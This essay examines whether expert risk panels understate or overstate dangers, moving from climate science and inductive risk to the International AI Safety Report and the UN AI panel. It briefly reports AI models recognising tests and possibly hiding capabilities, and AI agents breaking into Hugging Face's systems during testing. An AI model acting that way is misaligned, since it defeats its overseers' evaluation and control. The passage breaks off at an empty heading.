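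P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(faulty) × P(disaster if faulty)

One published limit put the chance of producing a dangerous particle at Brookhaven below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind this limit is faulty, and that the annual chance of producing such a particle would then be 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10 million, which is 50 times the published limit. The worry is realistic, because *Probing the Improbable* reports a demonstrated flaw in an argument that was pivotal to the Brookhaven safety assessment. A figure already close to zero has little room to fall, so a hidden mistake is more likely to mean that the real risk is higher.

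### When to expect understatement

These causes and explanations suggest when a reader should suspect that a panel has been too mild. Nobody has tested the conditions below as a set, and none of them shows by itself that a particular report is wrong. Understatement is most to be expected when several of them hold at once:

- Nobody has an accepted way to calculate the worst part of the threat, so the panel leaves it out and readers count it as zero.
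- The uncertainty extends much further towards bad outcomes than good ones, and the panel publishes only what all its members accept.
- A false alarm would embarrass named people within months, while a missed threat would come to light decades later or never.
- Organised critics attack alarming findings, and nobody attacks reassuring ones with the same force.
- The subject has a bad name, so few researchers have studied it.
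- The panel's members, or their employers, would lose something if they found a serious danger.
- The governments that would have to pay for a remedy have more say over the wording than those that would suffer the harm.
- The process is speeding up, or estimates have risen since the panel stopped accepting new papers.

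## When is caution about alarming findings a mistake?

Demanding strong evidence before announcing bad news is sometimes right. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency doctors and criminal courts, both of which work with uncertain evidence but require different amounts of it. Doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. Courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

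### Inductive risk

Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, meaning the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim, together with the harm each error would do. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, according to *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000). The problem arises because evidence never settles a general claim completely. For example, scientists in the late nineteenth century widely accepted that one chemical element could not turn into another, until the discovery of radioactivity proved them wrong (Douglas, 2009, *Science Wars and Policy Wars*). Anyone who accepts a claim has therefore decided that the evidence is good enough, and could still be mistaken.

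Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the decision to accept a hypothesis depends on ethics as well as evidence. We want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but we accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

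Scientists often rely on convention instead. The usual 5% level of statistical significance means that if a chemical has no effect, about one experiment in twenty will seem to show one. The same level applies whether missing a real effect would kill people or do little harm. Brysse and colleagues note that some statisticians consider a missed effect a missed opportunity rather than an error.

### How probable should a threat be before a panel warns of it?

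The argument leads to a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a threat is real, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the extra loss if the threat is real and nobody warns of it. Then

expected cost of warning = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of silence = p × L

Warning is worthwhile when silence would cost more, which happens when

p > C ÷ (C + L)

The right-hand side is the bar that the probability has to clear, and only the ratio of the two costs affects it:

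| Example (the ratios are illustrative) | Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| A court that thinks a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal | 10 : 1 | 91% |
| A panellist whose reputation suffers three times as much from a false alarm | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| Someone who minds both errors equally | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| A public facing a disaster twenty times as costly as a false alarm | 1 : 20 | 5% |

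Suppose a panel thinks there is a 30% chance of the disaster in the last row. A false alarm does the public 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20, so the expected harm is 0.7 units with a warning and 6 without one. A panellist loses 3 units of reputation from a false alarm and 1 from a miss, so the expected loss is 2.1 units with a warning and 0.3 without one. The panellist is therefore better off saying nothing, even though the public is better off with a warning. The same conflict arises for every probability between 5% and 75%.

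This gives one precise meaning to "bias". A panel is too cautious about alarming findings when the possible harm to its members leads it to require stronger evidence than the possible harm to the public would justify. This can happen even if nobody on the panel believes anything false. The 3 to 1 ratio is invented, although there is some evidence that scientists fear false alarms more than misses. Most panellists presumably care about the public as well as their reputations, so the strength of evidence they require would fall somewhere between what each concern alone would lead them to require.

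A high bar is not always a mistake. If the threat is minor and the response expensive, the consequences for the public could justify a bar of 75%. People also disagree about how much each kind of error matters. In Douglas's main example, the regulation of toxic chemicals called dioxins, a false positive creates unnecessary expense for industry and a false negative harms public health. She thinks any plausible view gives both some weight, but she does not claim that there is one correct balance.

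### The same rule for a number

A panel projecting sea level has to choose a number rather than whether to warn. Suppose each centimetre that a published estimate turns out too high costs a panellist three times as much as each centimetre too low. Raising the estimate by one more centimetre costs 3 units if the true value lies below it and saves 1 unit if the true value lies above it. The panellist should keep raising the estimate until

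3 × P(true value is lower) = 1 × P(true value is higher)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first must be one quarter, and the panellist's best number is the 25th percentile. The earlier invented projection has a central estimate of 60 cm and a standard deviation of about 21 cm. On a bell curve, the 25th percentile is 0.67 standard deviations below the centre, or about 46 cm. The panellist therefore does best by publishing a figure 14 cm below the 60 cm they believe is the middle value.

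A planner may need the opposite. If each centimetre of shortfall in a sea wall costs twenty times as much as a centimetre of excess height, the same reasoning gives the 95th percentile (20 ÷ 21), or about 95 cm. The top of the IPCC's "likely" range, at about the 83rd percentile, suits a planner for whom a centimetre of shortfall costs only about five times as much. A panel that chooses a percentile therefore also chooses a cost ratio, even if it never discusses one.

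### Should scientists leave the weighing to others?

Many philosophers and scientists think that a panel should not weigh the consequences of error. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued against Rudner that scientists do not need to accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is, and the people who use the result can decide what to do.

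This is a serious objection because an error would harm some users more than others. The owner of a seaside car park and the designer of a nuclear power station need different standards of evidence, and a panel that applies one standard for both makes a decision that should be theirs. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, argues that critics of value-free science have not properly answered this concern for users' autonomy, or the concern that the public will stop trusting scientists whose values influence their conclusions. He wants to minimise, but not exclude, the influence of such values when scientists accept or reject claims. IPCC authors seem to share the older ideal of value-free science. Gundersen interviewed some of them for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* and found that they aim to keep moral and political values out of their advice.

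Rudner anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 30%. That doesn't follow, since people can be 30% confident of something without accepting a theory about their own confidence. But a panel that publishes a figure still has to decide when it has done enough work to publish, and whether to write "30%" or "between 10% and 50%". Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion that advisers cannot in practice avoid value judgements.

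Douglas's better reply is that scientists make many such decisions before anyone calculates a probability. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats fed dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so much that they voted, and they called agreement among four of them a "consensus". Their count led Maine to relax its regulation.

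A pathologist who classifies every doubtful growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who classifies them all as cancer would. Hiding which rats received which dose would normally help, and Douglas supports it. But it could not work fully here, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses, the groups with the most doubtful growths, showed visible signs of poisoning. Once these choices have gone into a probability, a regulator will find them hard to identify and even harder to reverse.

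The study also had only 50 female rats in each group. If the lowest dose caused cancer in one extra rat in a hundred, a group would have half an extra case on average, which would be indistinguishable from chance. A report of "no effect at this dose" would then mean only that the study was too small to detect one. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study with only 200 rats.

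Another defence of value-free advice is that scientists can hedge. If they are unsure of a claim, they can make a weaker one that is practically certain, such as "we cannot rule out a rise of more than a metre", without giving a probability. The pathologists could similarly have reported the doubtful growths as a separate category. Hedging is honest and often useful, but a panel can hedge so heavily that its statement no longer helps anyone decide. Readers may also overlook the hedge, as many did with the 2007 sea-level table.

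A panel that follows Jeffrey in reporting probabilities also can't leave out a threat because it seems too unlikely to mention. It has to publish a 5% risk as a 5% risk. If it omitted the risk, it would be applying its own threshold, which Jeffrey said scientists should not do.

### Do false alarms use up credibility?

If a panel warned of many independent threats that each had a 5% chance of being real, about 19 out of 20 warnings would be false alarms. People might then ignore the one that was real. Jonathan Shanklin, the ozone researcher, told Brysse's team that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle", meaning that if you warn too often, nobody believes you when the threat is real.

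He had mixed up two stories that, as Brysse and colleagues point out, have different morals. The boy who cried wolf lost his credibility, so people ignored a real danger. Chicken Little's friends believed her about an imaginary danger, and a fox ate them. A false alarm can therefore do harm later, because people have stopped listening, or at once, because they act on it.

Both harms belong in C, so they raise the bar. Suppose lost trust makes a false alarm four times as harmful as in the example with the 5% bar. The new bar is 4 ÷ (4 + 20), or about 17%. The objection therefore justifies more caution, but not the panellist's 75%, which would require a false alarm to be sixty times as harmful as in that example. Misses can also damage trust, which lowers the bar again. Brysse and colleagues ask what credibility is for if scientists never use it to give a warning.

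How much a false alarm reduces trust depends on the wording and the audience. A panel that gives a 5% chance of disaster has not made a mistake if no disaster happens, but NASA's experience in 1992 suggests that careful wording offers limited protection against losing trust.

Oreskes (2020), in *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?*, doubts that scientists are mainly worried about the public's trust. When she and her colleagues asked them about speaking up, many said they would lose credibility, apparently with other scientists. They spoke of harm to their reputations in general and did not mention lost grants or rejected papers. Many cited Hansen as a warning. Oreskes replies that she knows of no evidence that the public trusted him less after he spoke out, and that he has won many prizes. But prizes come from admirers and show little about people who already distrusted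 him. Her interviews are better evidence of what scientists fear than of how the public reacts.

### "Big Bang, Low Bar"

Price applies the argument to public debate about AI. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks even experts forget this principle because it has no familiar slogan like "correlation is not causation", and he suggests his title as one.

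Price criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival, were not constructive. It also suggested that such talk helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replies that some of the field's leading scientists had raised these concerns, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss them with the certainty that such high stakes require. He does not claim that the scientists were right, and he accepts that major figures in the field disagreed with them, but he thinks that those who want to set the risk aside have the heavier burden of proof.

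Price compares the case with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned the day before that it was too cold to launch safely. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the engineers who opposed the launch had designed the part that failed, and nobody has such direct knowledge of an AI system that does not exist yet.

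He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The figure is hard to apply because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, and it is not clear what would count as one "flight" of an AI system.

*Nature*'s editors could accept Price's principle and still disagree with him. Their complaint that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms implies that a false alarm does a lot of damage, which would raise C. Price answers that governments need to deal with both kinds of risk and that the same community can work on them together. If so, the distraction does less damage than the editors feared. But he acknowledges that money and attention are limited, and he does not estimate how much damage the distraction does, so his case against the editorial's priorities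 is weaker than his case against its confidence.

Another objection to Price is that a low enough bar admits any story that is terrible enough. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger threatens unimaginable harm unless you hand over your wallet, and even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify paying. Price replies that we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But the first reply leaves open who counts as an expert, and the second depends on probabilities that other experts reject. One can also reply that an invented disaster usually has an equally plausible opposite, in which paying the stranger causes the harm, so without evidence favouring one story over the other, there is no reason to act on either.

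The bar also depends on the proposed response, because C is the cost of that response. If a research programme costs 1 unit and would prevent 100 units of harm from a real threat, then acting on a false alarm wastes 1 unit and failing to act on a real threat loses 99, so the bar is 1%. A ban that costs 250 units and would prevent 1,000 units of harm has a bar of 25%. If the threat has a 5% chance of being real, the research is worth doing but the ban is not. People who disagree about whether to "take a risk seriously" may agree on its probability but have different responses in mind.

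### Scientists as sentinels

Oreskes argues that scientists have a "sentinel" obligation to warn the public about threats it could not otherwise discover. She holds up as a model the chemist Sherwood Rowland, who predicted that industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer and then campaigned for controls on them. Some colleagues wanted to keep him off ozone assessments because of his activism, even though the panels sometimes included industry scientists.

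She imagines what would have happened if Rowland and his colleagues had published only in scientific journals. Fifty years later, doctors notice a surge in skin cancer and cataracts, and farmers lose crops and livestock. A commission searches the literature, finds the old prediction and realises that it is too late.

The cost rule supports part of Oreskes's argument. One scientist's silence makes little difference if many other people would raise the alarm anyway, but all of L depends on that scientist if nobody else can. Rowland is an easy case, though, because he was right. A duty to warn has to be judged by all the warnings it would produce, including those that prove false. Oreskes also does not say how probable a threat must be before the duty applies.

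Oreskes thinks scientists should limit their warnings to subjects in which they are experts. Someone who understands how a chemical destroys ozone is unlikely to be an expert on taxes or treaties, and should usually leave the remedy to people who are. *Merchants of Doubt*, her book with Erik Conway, describes prominent physicists who cast doubt on research into tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. She thinks the range of subjects should have made people suspicious, because nobody is an expert on all of them.

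### Mentioning a risk is different from believing it

None of these arguments justifies saying that a threat is more probable than the evidence suggests. Douglas rejects the idea that science should be free of values, but she insists that values must not dictate what scientists believe, since wanting something to be true does not make it so. In her view, as described in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), values may help scientists decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, but science becomes politicised when values take the place of evidence.

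If a panel thinks a disaster has a 5% chance, its severity is a good reason to put the risk in the summary and study it further, but not to report the chance as 20%. Shanklin's complaint about the IPCC's best guesses concerned misreported beliefs, whereas Neil Harris's complaint about neglected extremes concerned too strict a standard for considering a risk.

Inflating the estimate can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose a panel's central estimate is 60 cm, but it publishes 74 cm, the 75th percentile, because it thinks an underestimate would do more harm. A planner who does not know this takes 74 cm as the middle value and adds the usual 35 cm to reach the 95th percentile. The wall will then allow for 109 cm instead of the 95 cm the planner wanted, because the panel and the planner each added a margin for the same danger.

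## Do the same pressures act on AI risk panels?

The evidence for these pressures comes mostly from climate science, but governments now also rely on AI risk panels, expert groups that assess what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. Two of these panels are international. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which had full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The other is a United Nations panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two of his senior advisers on the safety report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel, so agreement between the two bodies is not fully independent confirmation.

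### Who controls the International AI Safety Report?

Governments asked for the report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It covers general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots that write essays and computer code. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what these systems can do, and made no policy recommendations.

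More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and just over 30 of them wrote the text. Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, to companies and civil society groups, and to an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products the report assesses.

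Government nominees can comment on the report but cannot block it. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the final wording. Nominees see drafts and try to agree on them, and if they fail, the chair decides. A nominee who still objects can ask to have the objection recorded in a footnote or appendix. The UK government based these rules partly on the IPCC's, but left out line-by-line approval by governments. It wrote them for the first report, and Bengio and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the 2026 edition, where the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writers used comments where they thought it appropriate.

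Governments may still influence the text through their comments. Some nominees are university professors, but Canada's is its Chief Science Advisor. The IPCC publishes review comments and the writers' replies, but the 2024 rules do not require anyone to do so, so an outsider cannot tell whether a sentence changed because a government disliked it.

The United States supported the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 one, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. It is not on the list of countries with a nominee, though researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped to write the report. The US decision could have made the wording stronger, by removing a reviewer that might have asked for milder statements, or more cautious, if the writers hoped to win the government back. There is no public evidence of either.

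### Who controls the UN panel?

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs the next month. The members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and serve in a personal capacity.

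They wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva that July. They plan a fuller one for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Like the safety report's writers, they leave recommendations to others.

An Oxford document, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that a separate advisory council should be able to change the wording of the panel's annual report by a two-thirds majority, to encourage political support. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) instead claims full discretion over the content, and it has since stated that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

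Bengio explained the thinking at a press briefing on 1 July, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. He said that truth gets distorted when it mixes with people's preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. The panel's designers therefore deliberately removed one suspected cause of mild wording.

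Governments can influence a panel without editing its reports. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that member states appointed the panel's members from the Secretary-General's shortlist, and that its reports follow a political calendar it does not control. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund pay for the panel, but it has not disclosed how much each gives, on what conditions, or what interests its members have. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

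### How the panels word the worst outcomes

In the safety report's executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". They write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". They add that systems are improving in relevant areas, and that models more often recognise when someone is testing them, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

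The reassuring sentence has no hedge, although judgements like it rest on tests that the writers call unreliable a few lines later. A panel that demanded equal evidence for good and bad news might instead have written that nobody has found such capabilities. A single sentence doesn't establish a pattern, but this is the kind of asymmetry that the least-drama hypothesis predicts.

The wording on biological weapons is more guarded. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues write that it "remains difficult to assess" how much practical obstacles still hold people back.

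The summary presents disagreement in two ways. On jobs, it explains who disagrees and why. Some economists expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. On the future of AI, it lists three plausible possibilities for the years to 2030, in which progress slows or stops, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically. It doesn't indicate how many experts expect each outcome.

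In July the UN panel wrote that the gap between improving capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In September it published a brief about an incident in which AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system.

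This definition is broader than the safety report's. An agent that escapes its limits for a few days before its developer shuts it down could count as a loss of control for the UN panel, but not for the safety report, because people regained control. The threat therefore appears to change more between the February and September statements than the new evidence alone would justify. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its own uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

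### Acting before the evidence is complete

Both panels say governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. According to Bengio and colleagues, a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

In terms of the earlier rule for weighing false alarms against missed threats, the panel names the harm from each error but does not compare the two. One would expect this from a panel that makes no recommendations. As a result, a minister who wants to wait and one who wants to act can both quote the same paragraph in support.

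The UN panel's executive summary puts more weight on the danger of delay, warning that by the time the evidence exists "it might be too late". At the briefing, Ressa said that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it.

### Which of the conditions hold?

The conditions that encourage understatement apply unevenly to the two panels:

| Condition | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
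|---|---|---|
| Norms of restraint | Present | Present, and openly stated |
| Fear of ridicule | Mostly absent among senior members | Mostly absent among senior members |
| Attacks on alarming findings | Little direct evidence | Reversed in part, since critics push both ways |
| The push for one voice | Weaker, because the chair can decide | Present |
| State interests in the wording | Present as comments, absent as approval | Absent as approval, possible through appointments and timing |
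| Reluctance to give numbers | Present for the worst risks | Present for the worst risks |
| Slow publication against fast change | Present | Present, though short briefs reduce it |

The clearest evidence of restraint comes from Ressa, who told reporters that they were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they build towards the centre rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, and "the most contested findings demand the most evidence". The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) also reports her saying that the panel was deliberately cautious.

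This is close to the double standard that Brysse and colleagues described, but Ressa's panel asked for more evidence when a finding was contested, and reassuring findings can be contested too. Demanding extra evidence for both alarming and reassuring findings makes reports vague, but it doesn't necessarily make them understate the risk.

When members disagree about how dangerous AI is, publishing only the level of danger they all accept produces a minimum. If they instead settle on a middle position, some of them will think the report too alarming. The panel's disclaimer fits the middle position better, because it describes a "broad consensus" in which no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa also had a reason to call the findings a minimum, since she wanted governments to act on them. Her account is useful evidence of how the panel worked, but she gave it at a press event while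 presenting the report, and other members might describe the negotiations differently. For the safety report, the writers' motives can only be inferred from its rules and text.

The co-chairs disagreed about whether another group of experts was reticent. A Reuters reporter asked why the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank seemed so unconcerned about the economic gap that AI might open between countries. Bengio replied that economists wait for data, and that studies of AI and jobs take one or two years. He said this conservative habit had earned such institutions a good reputation but might not suit a technology moving so fast. Ressa thought the institutions were studying the problem and described their position as "honest uncertainty", because forecasts of AI's economic effect differ by a factor of ten. Hansen had faced the same difficulty in interpreting his colleagues' silence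 about sea level, which could have meant fear or doubt.

Ridicule seems to be a smaller problem than it was for some of the scientists Hansen described. Bengio told the briefing that some scenarios sound like science fiction, but still explained one in which AI systems design ever better successors. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned publicly of catastrophe, are senior advisers to the safety report. Scientists this eminent can withstand some mockery. Junior writers may feel less safe, but nobody has published evidence on that.

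The UN panel on AI was criticized from both directions. Tucker and colleagues objected that its report foregrounds catastrophic risk, while at the briefing an Agence France-Presse reporter asked whether the panel should say that a certain course could mean the end of humanity. Brysse and colleagues could argue that outside pressure pushed climate scientists toward understatement, but the UN panel can expect complaints whether it emphasizes catastrophic risk or plays it down.

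### Numbers and delay

Both panels use numbers. The safety report includes four scenarios from the OECD and capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. The UN panel gives figures for computing power, users and test scores. But neither executive summary gives a probability of a catastrophe or of losing control of AI.

They have a sound reason for this. Coastal floods have a long record, while the evidence for some AI risks consists of laboratory studies, modelling and theory, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The IPCC had a similar reason for giving no best estimate of fast ice loss in 2007. The effect on readers may also be similar, because when a report gives a figure for the number of users but none for the chance of disaster, the number of users is easier to quote. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to adopt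 calibrated terms for confidence, like those of the IPCC, which would show how strong the evidence is without implying false precision.

Delay affects AI panels more than climate panels, even though they publish more often. An IPCC assessment takes much longer, but the sea does not rise much in the meantime. The safety report used evidence published before December 2025. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace continued, the growth since the report's newest evidence would be

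growth = 2^(months since the evidence ÷ doubling time in months)

By the end of January 2027, 14 months later, AI systems would be completing tasks 4 times as long if task length doubled every 7 months (2^(14 ÷ 7)), or about 11 times as long if it doubled every 4 months (2^(14 ÷ 4)). A minister who consulted the report just before its next yearly edition would find descriptions of much weaker systems than those that existed by then, even if every sentence was accurate when the writers finished it.

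This is a reason to expect assessments to understate capabilities, though not necessarily risks, because old evidence omits new safeguards as well as new abilities. But the UN panel judged in September that safeguards are not keeping pace. Its short briefs partly remedy the delay. The one on the Hugging Face incident came out only weeks afterward, in an unedited advance version.

### Pressures towards alarm

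Other incentives could make AI panels overstate threats, and some of them have no close equivalent in climate science.

AI companies may gain from dramatic claims about their own products, because a company that says its model is powerful enough to be dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. The *Nature* editorial that Huw Price criticised made a similar charge. Oil companies, by contrast, never had much to gain by exaggerating global warming. But AI developers also have reasons to play danger down, since a proven danger can bring regulation, lawsuits and delayed releases. They most likely exaggerate what their systems can do and understate the harm that could follow.

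Developers' claims matter to the panels because developers supply much of the evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns against companies assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on test scores, the estimate of doubling times and other evidence from developers or people close to them. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this reliance. Bengio and colleagues make one such correction in the safety report by warning of an "evaluation gap": systems often do better on standard tests than in practical work, because the tests leave out the complications of real tasks. A panel that read test scores as a measure of usefulness would therefore overstate what AI can do. It could also understate the danger if it relied on the same scores, because models that recognise a test may hide what they can do.

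Researchers who fear a catastrophe may also be more likely to join a panel on AI risk, since people who think the danger is remote have less reason to spend months on the work. As chair of the safety report, Bengio chooses its writers, and he has a strong public view of the danger. He is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit organisation that works on safer designs for AI. Several of the writers come from organisations that exist largely to study the risks of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. Their employers do not prove what they believe, and experts on a danger tend to work for organisations that study it. The UN panel is more varied, including doctors, economists and a philosopher as well as computer scientists, and its chairs did not choose its members.

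Self-selection and consensus could work against each other, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20% of researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and the other 80% put it at 2%. The average across the field is 5.6%. If the worried researchers are three times as likely to join a panel, they make up 43% of its members, and the panel's average rises to 9.7%. But if the panel publishes only the level of risk that every member accepts, it will publish 2%, which is below the field's average. Someone who examined only the panel's membership or only its procedure would therefore see just one of the two effects. Finding out which effect is larger would require each member's own estimate from before the discussions began, as well as a survey of researchers who did not join.

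A report could describe each risk fairly and still leave readers with too gloomy a view of AI as a whole, because of its choice of subject. The safety report deliberately focuses on risks. Bengio and colleagues mention medical, scientific and educational benefits but leave the details to others, and in 2026 they also dropped privacy, copyright, bias and environmental effects to concentrate on the frontier of AI.

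Tucker and colleagues make a related complaint about the UN panel. They find it unclear why catastrophic risk gets more attention than the everyday harms and inequalities of existing AI, and they note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. The executive summary only partly supports this complaint. It describes sexual abuse images, deaths linked to chatbots that flatter their users, and criminal hacking before catastrophe, and it returns repeatedly to inequality between countries. But they are right that the panel does not explain how it ranked its subjects, so readers can't tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the members' research interests.

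Panels can also gain attention by sounding alarmed. Ressa told reporters that careful, hedged warnings are quiet and that "quiet loses to loud". The panel has reason to want attention, and it released its September brief while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The press release says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is much stronger than the language of the July summary. New evidence may justify part of the difference. But press releases also tend to be more dramatic than the work they announce, as Stephen Schneider conceded about short news items, so this sentence is weak evidence of how the members weigh findings among themselves.

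### Two critiques from inside the process

Two works published in 2025 disagree about which error is more likely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations must reorganise their work around a new technology before it changes much, and people adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, an assessment that predicts AI's effects on the world directly from test results overstates how quickly the threat will develop, and probably how large it will be.

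Narayanan and Kapoor also consider some drastic precautions dangerous in themselves. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' defences. They prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever happens. In the cost rule's terms, they think a false alarm can do great harm, so they set a high bar for drastic action.

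Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between trying a tool and depending on it. The UN panel's adoption figures seem to count against them, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas electricity took decades to reach most households. But the panel's figure of more than a billion users includes anyone who asks a chatbot one question a week, even if they have changed little about how they work.

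*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that a high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because research favours harms that are easy to measure and have already happened, and because companies decide how much outsiders can see. Ressa made the same point about companies at the UN briefing, saying that developers can watch their systems behave in the real world while everyone else sees only what the developers choose to share. The paper also warns that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

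That history shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence. It does not show that the evidence will eventually turn out as bad as feared, since people remember tobacco because the danger was real. But Casper and his co-authors do not base their proposals on that assumption. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document systems and report on their risks. These rules would do little harm if the threat turned out not to be real, so they need little evidence to justify them.

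Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect more evidence, so the two sides disagree less about transparency than about what to do while evidence is missing. All five might support a duty to report incidents, but they would be far less likely to agree on restricting a powerful model that has not yet caused harm.

Kapoor and Casper both helped to write the 2026 safety report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so the report did not exclude either critique. A panel made up only of people who fear catastrophe would not have chosen Narayanan. But Bengio and colleagues write only that contributors "differ on some points", and the executive summary does not identify who doubted which statements. The 2024 rules give the governments' nominees, but not the writers, a named place for dissent.

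## Have AI assessments been too mild or too alarming so far?

AI risk panels have published only since 2024, so there is much less to check than in climate science. Some forecasts of AI capabilities have been too high and others too low. Successive editions of the International AI Safety Report have described some serious hazards in stronger terms, but a trial that tested one of the gravest fears, AI help with biological weapons, found no measurable effect.

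A forecaster who underestimates AI systems' test scores has not necessarily understated a threat, because the scores measure capability rather than risk. A system can get better at programming without harming anyone, and a weak system can do damage if people trust it too much.

### Forecasts that were too low

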